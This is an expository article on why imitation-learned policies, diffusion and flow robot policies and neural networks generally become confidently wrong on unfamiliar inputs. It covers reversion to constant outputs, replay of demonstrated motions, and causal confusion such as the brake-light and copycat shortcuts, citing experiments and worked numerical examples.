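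Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a fixed *bias*. Kang and colleagues argue that training shapes the weights around the few directions in which familiar features vary. Unfamiliar features lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication makes them smaller, and the shrinkage builds up over the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When the researchers calculated what a trained network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, the answer was close to the best constant prediction. They saw similar behaviour with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, and they proved parts of the account for simplified ReLU networks.

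Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Images of digits altered by an attacker to fool the network produced larger features than normal, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The outputs of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but not when they were speckled with noise. Its estimates were higher for the speckled faces, and the researchers suspect that it responded to rough texture as if it were wrinkles. The network's features therefore don't shrink when an unfamiliar input contains a strong version of one it relies on.

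The drift can also stop well short of the constant prediction. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the best constant prediction gives each a probability of 0.10. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found an average confidence of 0.95 on familiar test images, 0.76 on photographs of other objects and 0.83 on noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but it stayed much closer to 1 than to 0.10.

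### The default for a policy

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning for future work, so applying their result to policies is an inference, but the constants follow from the losses. Suppose the driver in the recordings steers straight in 90% of frames, left in 5% and right in 5%.

| Training loss | Best constant prediction | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of all demonstrated actions | The average steering angle, close to straight |
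| Cross-entropy (negative log-likelihood over separate actions) | Overall frequency of each action | "Straight" with probability 0.90 |
| Gaussian with learned spread | Mean and variance of all demonstrated actions | Close to straight, with the driver's overall spread |

A constant prediction that puts 90% probability on one action is already confident. In an ordinary classification test with balanced classes, drifting towards the constant lowers a network's confidence, so low confidence serves as a rough warning there. Driving recordings are seldom balanced, and in this example a network that reverts to the constant drives the car straight ahead with 90% confidence.

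Suppose the biases alone give scores of 2.89 for straight and 0 for both left and right, which softmax turns into the frequencies above. On a familiar left-hand bend, the features add 6 to the score for left. The next table shows how the output moves toward the default if snow covers the same bend and the features' contribution shrinks.

| Contribution of the features | Left | Straight | Action taken |
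|---|---|---|---|
| Full (6) | 0.96 | 0.04 | Left |
| Half (3) | 0.51 | 0.46 | Left |
| One tenth (0.6) | 0.09 | 0.86 | Straight |
| None (0) | 0.05 | 0.90 | Straight |

As the snow gets heavier, the policy's confidence in its action falls from 0.96 to about 0.5 and then climbs back to 0.90, by which point the car leaves the road instead of taking the bend. An alarm set to sound when confidence is below 0.8 would work in light snow but would not sound in heavy snow.

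With squared error, the default may be an action that nobody ever demonstrated, like the average course that runs straight into the traffic cone. (Diffusion and flow policies don't output a mean, so their fallback motions look more like whole demonstrations.)

Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant output in some ways more dangerous than runaway growth, because a plausible, moderate output is less likely to raise suspicion. For example, a car that keeps going straight looks normal until the road bends, so the fault is harder to notice than a steering wheel turned as far as it will go.

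### Why the predicted spread misses missing data

A Gaussian policy with a learned spread seems to offer a direct measure of doubt. For one recorded action a, with predicted mean μ and spread σ, its loss is, up to constants,

ln σ² + (a − μ)²/σ²

Averaged over many recordings of the same state, the loss is lowest when μ is the driver's mean action and σ² is the average squared distance from that mean. If the driver's steering in that state has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the best σ is 2 degrees. The loss thus trains σ to match aleatoric uncertainty, and more recordings of the same state would leave the best σ at about 2 degrees.

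Very small samples can make the network even more overconfident. If a flexible network fits each state separately, the variance it estimates from four recordings is on average a quarter too low, because the fitted mean is closer to those four actions than the true mean is. With a single recording, the network can match the action exactly, and the loss then keeps falling as σ shrinks towards zero. Real networks share weights between states, which limits this effect, but nothing in the loss rewards a larger spread where recordings are scarce.

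Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance of their Gaussian models grew on rotated digits and noisy photographs. This fits the drift towards a default, because the default variance is the variance of all the training labels, which is usually larger than the variance for any one input. For a policy, the overall variance is the average variance within a state plus the variance of the mean action across states. Suppose the driver's steering angle has a standard deviation of 1 degree within a state. On a nearly straight road, where the mean angle has a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees across states, the default standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12 degrees. On a winding road, where the mean angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the default is about 10.05 degrees.

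The spread predicted by a lost car's network would therefore increase tenfold if the network had been trained on mountain roads, but by 12% if it had been trained on a motorway. Neither figure depends on how many recordings are missing. The increase is also unreliable, since the age-estimating network that moved away from its default on speckled faces was a Gaussian model too. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires another method, such as comparing several separately trained networks.

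### Making the default a cautious one

If a network tends to output a constant far from its training data, an engineer can try to choose a loss that makes this constant a safe output. Kang and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that could also abstain. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.8.

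In one experiment, a network trained with squared error predicted the reward for naming each class and for abstaining, then picked the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. On four datasets, the network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label for a training image. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more on unfamiliar ones.

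Kang and colleagues do not present this as the best way to abstain. The standard classifier was a weak baseline, since a user could have ignored any of its answers below 80% confidence. Their upper bound was a classifier with such a threshold, whose probabilities they had calibrated on the unfamiliar images. The reward predictor's advantage is that it needed no such images.

The scheme needs adjusting for the car. With 90% of frames labelled "straight", always driving straight earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which beats abstaining. The reward predictor would then fall back on driving straight, just like the ordinary policy. Raising the penalty to −10 lowers that average to −0.1, which makes abstaining the default, but the policy must then be more than 91% sure before it acts anywhere, including on familiar roads.

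Demonstrations also lack some of the information the scheme needs. If a photograph is labeled "cat", then "dog" is wrong, but a recording of a driver passing a traffic cone on the left does not show that passing on the right would have been wrong. Someone would have to supply rewards for the actions the driver did not take.

### What to expect of a policy

The straight-line result matters most for small policies without normalisation that read a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. Such a policy extends whatever trend it learned at the edge of its data, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network can learn the function |x| from a short interval around zero and continue it correctly far outside, because the function is made of straight lines. If the driver in the recordings wobbled by up to 10 cm and corrected by 1 degree for every 5 cm, the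 extended line gives a correction of 10 degrees at half a metre off course, which may well bring the car back. If the driver never wobbled, the recordings do not determine the slope, and the car may steer harder towards the verge the closer it gets.

Large policies that read camera images through normalised layers should more often fall back on common actions. Their apparent confidence then depends on how heavily the demonstrations favoured those actions, and strong but misleading features can still push the policies away from them.

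Neither result covers the start of a drift very well. When a car is 20 cm off centre, its camera image differs only slightly from the training recordings. The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, and features shrink more as inputs become less familiar. Both results are therefore compatible with a policy whose confidence hardly changes during the first seconds, when a correction would be easiest.

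### Tests on large pretrained models

For a language model, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reported that a model's next-token distribution moves closer to these frequencies as it becomes less certain. It also identified individual neurons that push the output towards or away from these frequencies.

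Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a simple form of this fallback in four families of models, with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it holds its prediction as a long list of numbers, or vector. One fixed direction in the space of such vectors encodes the token frequencies. The length of the prediction along that direction gives a number λ, and the model's output is proportional to

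(token frequency)^λ × (a term that depends on the context)

λ sets how much the frequencies count, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. Across 200 encyclopaedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the experimenters shuffled the tokens, and it jumped back up when they spliced a second article into the middle of the first.

This is good evidence that large models have a frequency-based default, but weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar inputs. Every training text has a beginning, so a model sees plenty of examples from which to learn to rely on frequencies when it has little context. Of these tests, only the shuffled text is clearly unlike the training data. Larger models also relied less on frequencies late in a passage, but those passages were ordinary prose, so we can't infer from this trend how larger models behave on strange input. Falling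 back on frequencies makes a language model less confident because even the most common tokens, such as commas, make up a small share of text, but it would not have this effect on a policy with one dominant action.

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a model gets an unfamiliar question wrong, its answer resembles those it was fine-tuned to give to questions beyond its knowledge. If those training answers are "I don't know", the model tends to say the same to other unfamiliar questions. A robot could similarly be trained on strange scenes labeled "stop", though this again depends on someone collecting the right kinds of strange scenes.

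The closest test on robot policies is *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They showed frames from 16 simple video games to OpenVLA and two versions of π₀, all trained on robot data, and converted the outputs into game buttons. The policies mostly chose a few default buttons. OpenVLA most often chose "do nothing", which corresponds to the centre of its output range. The two versions of π₀ use the same pretrained vision-language model, but the flow version spread its choices over several central buttons, while the version that produces tokens concentrated on fewer.

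This looks like the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but converting the outputs to buttons causes some of it, because rounding maps any output near zero to a middle button. Also, the centre of the range is the mean demonstrated action only if the demonstrations balance around it.

Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that token-based policies are overconfident on such inputs, but their evidence is indirect. It consists largely of counts of which buttons the policies chose, and a policy can choose the same button every time while giving it a probability of only 0.2. Their calibration score adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the expert's choice. For a valid prediction, this sum is always 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the expert's button. OpenVLA generally scored above 1.5, so it gave the expert's button a probability of less than 0.25 on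 average. The score would be the same whether it spread the remaining probability evenly or put it all on one wrong button. A policy that gave ten buttons equal probability would score 1.8.

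## Why diffusion and flow policies replay demonstrated motions in new scenes

Diffusion and flow policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations tend to closely copy one demonstrated motion, whereas a squared-error policy may average several and hit the traffic cone. The copied motion is just as smooth in a scene where it makes no sense.

### From noise to an action chunk

Suppose a robot arm needs seven numbers per command and its policy predicts sixteen commands at a time, so an action chunk is a list of 112 numbers. A diffusion policy builds the list like this:

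1. The software fills the list with random numbers.
2. The network takes in the noisy list, the current camera images and the step number, and estimates the noise in each entry.
3. The software subtracts part of that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until little noise is left, and the robot executes the result.

During training, the software adds noise to a recorded chunk of actions, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy chunk and the images recorded with the original actions.

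Flow policies are similar, but their arithmetic is easier to follow. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which training mixes a recorded chunk a with noise z to get x = t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded chunk). The network learns to predict the direction a − z. In use, the software starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction.

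Suppose the training data contain only one chunk for a particular camera image. The noise in the mixture must then be (x − t·a)/(1 − t), so the best possible prediction is

direction = (a − x)/(1 − t)

The predicted direction always points straight at the recorded chunk. With ten steps, the last one starts at t = 0.9 and moves 0.1 times the predicted direction, which is exactly the remaining distance. Every random start therefore ends at the same chunk.

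If the same image is recorded with two actions, such as −1 for passing the cone on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, the best prediction is a weighted average of the directions toward the two actions. The weights become more unequal as the noise shrinks. At x = 0.1, the weight on +1 is about 1.5 times the weight on −1 when t = 0.5 and about 66 million times when t = 0.9, so the output ends at one of the two actions rather than between them.

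A network that fits its training data perfectly will therefore output only recorded chunks when given training images. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every training image is paired with just one chunk. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that a policy that memorises such data produces one action per image, even if the demonstrator would have chosen differently on another day. The formula doesn't cover images outside the training data, so only experiments can show what a policy does with them.

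### Twenty points on a star

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues first studied a toy problem without images. They trained diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star, varying the network size and the number of training points.

| Network size | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 parameters | Erratic points | Roughly a hexagon |
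| About 9.5 million parameters | The 20 training points | The whole star |

Diffusion policies for robots usually have over 100 million parameters and are trained on 50 to 200 demonstrations, so they most resemble the large network trained on 20 points. Even that network didn't always copy its training points. When He and colleagues replaced the star with an ellipse, it filled in the curve between points that happened to lie close together, but not across wider gaps.

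### Thirty ways to grasp a cup

He and colleagues then trained a diffusion policy to make a real robot arm grasp a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions spread evenly over the workspace, and left out a square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and from another on the robot's wrist. It succeeded at all 30 trained positions, and the researchers then gave it four kinds of test:

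- They placed the cup between trained positions.
- They moved it slowly from one trained position to another through the empty square.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a trained position but added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

A policy that generalised should blend neighbouring demonstrations when the cup is between them, and move erratically when it is shown the animal pictures. He and colleagues suspected that theirs would copy its training motions instead. To check for this, they calculated a similarity score:

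S = 1 − d(output, nearest demonstration) / d(nearest demonstration, second-nearest demonstration)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two motions. If the two nearest demonstrations are 40 mm apart, an output 2 mm from the nearer one scores 0.95, and an output halfway between them scores 0.5. Blends spread evenly between the two demonstrations would average 0.75, so only scores near 1 are clear evidence of copying.

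The scores were near 1 at the trained positions, and the policy kept producing near copies in all four kinds of test. When the cup was between trained positions, the motion closely matched one of the surrounding demonstrations. With distractors, most outputs matched the same one or two demonstrations, which apparently served as a default. Even with a cat or a dog in place of the fixed camera's view, the arm carried out a near copy of a training motion. (The wrist camera's image was not part of this swap, so some of the input may still have looked familiar.)

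The score measures how closely the arm copies a demonstration, not whether the motion was right for the scene. An arm that perfectly copies the demonstration for a cup on the far left scores 1 even if the cup is on the right. In a comparison on seven altered scenes, the diffusion policy chose the demonstration that fitted the cup's position in five scenes and a wrong one in two.

### A policy that is openly a lookup table

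He et al. argue that copying demonstrated motions helps when data are scarce. The policy observes the scene again after each chunk of actions, so it can react to changes by switching to a different piece of demonstration without inventing a new motion. To test this idea, they built the Action Lookup Table (ALT), which is designed to copy demonstrations.

ALT uses an image network to turn each recorded frame and the hand's position into a short list of numbers. Training brings the lists for two altered versions of the same frame closer together and pushes those for different frames apart. To choose actions, ALT computes the list for the current scene, finds the frame with the most similar stored list and plays back the actions recorded after that frame.

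The lookup policy matched the diffusion policy's success at all 30 trained positions. Each prediction took about 0.009 seconds instead of 2.65, and the model took up 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. A cruder lookup that compared raw pixels succeeded in only 63% of runs, so a good measure of similarity matters.

ALT also flags a scene as novel when even the best match falls below a set similarity, and the robot then switches to a safe fallback instead of copying. In a version that ignored the hand's position, a threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven altered scenes, while 0.75 flagged only two. The right setting is unclear because some of the altered scenes still led to the correct demonstration, so the robot didn't need to stop there. But ALT at least has a similarity value to check. If a diffusion policy performs a similar lookup inside its network, it outputs only the action chunk, with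 no indication of how poor the match was.

### Why overfitting can help

Engineers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. He et al. tried this with a third of their data held out. The held-out loss reached its minimum after about 650 steps, when the policy could not yet reproduce even the motions in its training data.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied the same pattern in OCBench, a simulator they built for robot-arm tasks. Its scripted demonstrations imitate human ones. Each follows a smooth, consistent plan, but the plans differ in grasp, speed and strategy. They trained flow policies on 30,000 demonstrations of one task and 10,000 of another. The held-out loss kept rising during training, but success generally did not fall, and it ended well above its level when the loss was lowest.

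More data sometimes made policies slightly worse. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did a little worse than those trained on 10,000 from the same scripts. On another, policies trained on 30,000 did worse than those trained on 10,000. The researchers averaged over four separately generated datasets of each size, so an unlucky sample is an unlikely explanation. The effect remained when they made the networks four times larger.

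Park and Levine hypothesize that overfitting keeps the policy close to the nearest demonstrated path. Following that path often works reasonably well even when the objects have moved a little, and staying near it prevents errors from compounding. They did not measure whether their policies follow the nearest demonstration, but they have indirect evidence from policies that received the same information scaled differently. These policies had almost identical held-out errors but acted differently in the states they reached, and their errors in those states predicted success better than the held-out errors did. This supports the idea that behaviour in new states matters, but not specifically that copying makes that behaviour good. Park and Levine also have no definite explanation for why more data hurts.

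Another of their experiments limits how much memorisation can explain. They trained policies on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, so overfitting to particular recordings was not possible. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions did much better. Memorising individual demonstrations is therefore not necessary for success, although it may help when data are limited. (Chunking can limit compounding errors, as Zhang and colleagues proved for stable systems, and Park and Levine found that it also helps a policy stick to a plan that a single observation does not reveal.)

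### Why the wrong motion looks right

A copied grasp keeps the demonstrator's steady approach and well-timed closing of the hand. These qualities help the robot succeed in a familiar scene, but in an unfamiliar one the arm may reach just as steadily for a place where there is no cup, and an onlooker can't tell from the motion that anything is wrong.

Comparing several actions sampled from the policy may not give a warning either. Chia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which an action is valid if one of its coordinates falls in any of four separate intervals, whose positions depend on the observation. They trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 observations with one valid action each, then sampled 1,000 actions for each of many new observations. However far a new observation was from the training data, the samples bunched around a single point. For 58% of the new observations,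 fewer than 15 of the 1,000 samples were valid, compared with 7% of training observations. A point chosen at random from the range the intervals span would be valid about 40% of the time.

As the observations became less familiar, the samples also stopped being exact copies of training actions, but they remained similar to each other. High action confidence can therefore persist after the copying that first produced it has stopped.

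Policies trained on simulated robot tasks show similar agreement. Pan and colleagues examined states where more than one action should have been reasonable, such as when a robot could push a T-shaped block around from either side. The sampled actions formed a single cluster. Using the average of 64 samples instead of a single sample barely changed the success rate, which fell from 80% to 76% on the hardest of three tasks. If the samples had been split between left and right, averaging them would probably have lowered the success rate much more.

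Pan and colleagues also nudged the robot off the demonstrated paths and compared the policies' actions with the expert's in nearby states. A flow policy's actions stayed closer to some combination of those expert actions than a regression policy's did, even though the two had similar held-out errors. They consider this a strength, especially for precise tasks, but do not know what causes it. However, a mistake that resembles an expert's action is harder to notice. The result doesn't prove that the flow policy copies individual expert actions, because a blend of several would do equally well on their measure.

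### Whether more data ends the replay

The cup experiment used one task and 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to larger datasets. In the artificial task, Chia and colleagues' policy almost never reproduced a training action when it was trained on 100,000 observations instead of 1,000. It also came close to the demonstrator's full range of choices, even though each observation was still paired with only one action.

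Replay depends on more than the amount of task data. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), the later conference version of the cup study, compares three policies trained on the same data. The diffusion policy copied demonstrations. ACT, a transformer that also predicts action chunks, and GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining, both blended them, but ACT performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes while GR00T performed well. The conference slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious account of GR00T, describing a mixture of blending and memorisation in unfamiliar scenes. Pretraining may therefore reduce replay without eliminating it.

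Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) examined VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*. A lookup policy that blended the actions from 13 similar recorded moments succeeded in 91.7% of runs, compared with 78.6% when it replayed only the nearest. For eight VLAs, they also measured the squared distance from each predicted chunk to the closest training chunk. The median was 0.62 to 0.99 times the figure for human demonstrations left out of the lookup table. Exact replay would bring this ratio close to zero, so these models stay near demonstrated behaviour without copying it exactly. But the demonstrations cover LIBERO densely, so the result is weak evidence about scenes far from the data.

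Much larger datasets do not guarantee better choices. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested two VLAs on picking up a named object from among five scattered at random on a simulated table. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed success from 2% to 1% for SmolVLA, the smaller model, and from 4% to 6% for π₀.₅. With 100 test runs per figure, chance could explain either change. In most failures, the arm made "smooth and confident" grasping motions towards seemingly arbitrary places.

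This is weak evidence about memorisation, because training with the default settings covered only about three quarters of the frames in the larger dataset and repeated none. The policies therefore had no chance to memorise those demonstrations one by one, yet their mistakes still looked confident. A policy can apparently learn what a good grasp looks like well before it learns where to aim it, so stopping policies from replaying demonstrated motions would not necessarily make their failures easier to see.

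## How a policy comes to treat its own actions as evidence

A policy can also be confidently wrong in a scene that looks ordinary. Its observations can include the effects of recent actions. Braking switches on a dashboard light, accelerating raises the speed, and two successive camera frames show what the driver has just done. In the demonstrations, a person who had a reason to act produced these effects, but once the policy is in control, its own actions produce them, whether or not those actions were appropriate.

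### Shortcuts that work on recordings

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one sees the images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network that cannot see the dashboard drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

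Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the brake. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with the driver on 2 frames out of 600. Held-out recordings give the same result, because the light follows the driver's foot there too. The driver brakes in only one of the 580 frames where the light is off, so a policy that relied on the light alone would learn to assign a 99.8% probability to not braking when the light is off. It would assign the same probability with a pedestrian straight ahead, because the light stays off until something presses the brake.

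Each image the policy sees may look ordinary, because the recordings contain a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off for every time the driver braked for someone. But such frames occur more often when the policy drives. The driver left that situation within a tenth of a second, while the policy stays in it until the car hits someone.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, a number on the screen showed the last move. The policy that saw this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy that did not, but it played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions had lower held-out error than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and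 had about twice as many collisions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many such cases to a policy that repeats the demonstrator's previous action. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action gets every frame right except the one in which the driver sets off, but when it controls the car, it never sets off.

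Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies, which saw two successive observations, were more predictable than the experts in every task. Their prediction error was about a third of the expert's for HalfCheetah and less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move. The policies with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward, but failure could partly explain the predictability, since the actions of a robot that has fallen over are easy to predict.

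A policy can learn the same habit from its speed reading. In driving data, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame, so a policy that reads its own speed learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In their simulator, it made cars stop too often and struggle to restart. The robot arms in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* that never left their rest pose may have had a similar problem.

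Both groups propose remedies that need no further help from the demonstrator. Codevilla and colleagues also train the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent that recovery. The second network also receives the correct next action as input, so the policy is trained to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action does not also contain.

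### Causal error or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues attribute the problem to a causal mistake. In the recordings, the brake light and braking go together, but to imitate the driver correctly, the policy has to match what the driver would do if someone else switched the light on, which is to ignore it. A policy that uses only the true causes of the driver's actions therefore stays correct however the states shift.

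Their remedy is to find those causes by experiment. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs masked out, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. They then run some of these policies and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem is covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. The causal diagnosis depends on a *confounder*, a common cause that distorts the relation between what the driver sees and what the driver does. The proposed confounder is the previous state and action, but the recordings include both, so plain cloning would learn the right policy given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs.

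In the brake-light example, two frames per stop distinguish the light from the pedestrian, so a policy that fits those frames as well as all the others has to use the pedestrian. The policy can rely on the light instead only if the network, the data or the optimisation leaves a small error on those two frames. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and they report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

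They sort imitation problems into three regimes by coverage and by whether the demonstrator is realizable, the assumption that Foster and colleagues needed. They measure coverage with C, the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the demonstrator did. C is infinite if the policy reaches a state that the demonstrator never visited. As before, ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's states, T is the horizon and u is the recoverability constant.

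| Regime | Demonstrator realizable? | Coverage | Extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No condition stated | Vanishes as ε goes to 0 | More data and a broad enough policy class |
| Goldilocks | No | C is finite | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Reweight the recordings, using a simulator |
| Hard | No | C is infinite | Up to T²ε | Ask the demonstrator about the policy's states, as in DAgger |

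With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 5, the bound in the middle regime is 50 if C is 10. If C is 200 or more, the bound reaches 1,000, the same as the quadratic bound.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE. In the simplest one, if the policy visits a state ten times as often as the demonstrator did, the recordings of that state count ten times as much in training. Retraining changes which states the policy visits, so ALICE alternates between running the current policy in a simulator and retraining it with new weights. If the weights are accurate, ALICE matches DAgger's bound of uTε without any new labels from the demonstrator.

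ALICE can only reweight existing recordings, so it would not help the car half a metre off centre if the driver who recorded the demonstrations never left the middle of the lane. The standard benchmarks also could not show much benefit from ALICE, because plain cloning with 25 demonstrations already came close to the expert's score on most tasks. On Walker2d, it scored 5,349, compared with the expert's 5,496. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. They speculate that many real problems fall in the middle regime.

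Spencer and colleagues have the better argument about the brake light, because the recordings contain everything that the driver reacted to. But their argument assumes unlimited data with full coverage, and practitioners keep running into the problem because their data doesn't meet that condition. Only 2 of 600 frames show that the light is the wrong cue, and a network can reach a low loss without learning from them.

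### A shortcut built into the label

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that no amount of data removes. A large robot policy stays fixed, and a human operator takes over whenever it goes wrong. A small network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the large policy's action, and the robot executes the large policy's action plus the learned correction. An engineer would naturally give the small network the large policy's action as an input.

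Suppose the large policy commands 10 mm to the left and the operator commands 4 mm, so the right correction is 4 − 10 = −6 mm. The small network can copy the −10 from its input, but it still has to work out the 4 from the camera images. In effect, it cancels the large policy's command and clones the operator from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the small network can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction and cloning the operator are equivalent problems.

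They therefore hide the large policy's action from the small correction network and show it only the length of the commanded step. In a small simulated test of placing a thermal pad, the VLA π₀.₅ succeeded in 57.5% of runs on its own, 40% with a correction network that saw its action, and 95% with one that did not. In many of the failures where the network saw the action, the gripper hovered over the target and made small back-and-forth movements until time ran out, so these failures at least looked hesitant.

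Guo and colleagues group this shortcut with the copycat, the stopped car, and VLAs that ignore their instructions, but they say it differs in being an exact solution of the training problem. That is true, though it does not refute Spencer and colleagues. With unlimited data and a large enough network, a clone of the operator would act as the operator does. The shortcut does harm because a small network has to learn the whole task from a few hours of takeovers.

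### When the demonstrator knew more

More data stops helping when the demonstrator acted on information missing from the recordings. Suppose a driver checks a mirror before moving into the left lane, which is free half the time, but the camera only faces forwards. In the recordings, whenever the car starts to move left, the lane is free and the driver completes the lane change. A policy that sees its own recent steering may start to move left on a guess. Its input then looks like that of a driver who has checked the mirror, so it continues with near certainty, even though there is a car alongside half the time.

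Strictly speaking, this goes beyond covariate shift, because the correct action for the same input has changed. Spencer and colleagues accept that such hidden common causes lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions and explain them with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, each arrangement is equally likely, and an expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. If it watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there:

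(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2, respectively. The formula is correct for predicting what happens when the expert chooses. Suppose the model must choose instead, without knowing where the prize is. It opens each box with probability 0.5, matching the frequencies in the records. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked.

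The mistake is to use the expert's chances for a choice that the expert did not make. The model opens box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The model's own choice is not evidence about the prize. In causal terms, the model should treat its action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which can affect what happens next but gives no information about what was already true. In general, when the model applies Bayes' rule, it should leave out the probability of its own past actions and keep the probability of what it observes afterwards.

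The error can persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the policy keeps pulling the same arm and never wins. The table gives the probability it should assign to that arm being the best, and the probability it reaches if it treats its own pulls as the expert's.

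| Pulls without a win | Own pulls treated as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a loss is only a third as likely. Together, a pull and a loss double the odds that the arm is the best one, so a policy that treats its own pulls as the expert's becomes surer of its choice each time it loses. In two of the three simulated runs Ortega and colleagues show, a policy that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. All three policies that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

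To train a policy that avoids the error, Ortega and colleagues let it act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. The loss depends on the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. This resembles DAgger but is needed for a different reason. DAgger matters less as a policy gets better at predicting the expert, but a larger network and more recordings don't remove the bias from hidden knowledge.

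Recordings alone cannot replace the expert here. If the policy opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what happens next, and a recording that does begin with box 2 comes from a run in which the prize was in box 2. The problem shrinks if the observations reveal the hidden fact, as when a rear camera shows the next lane.

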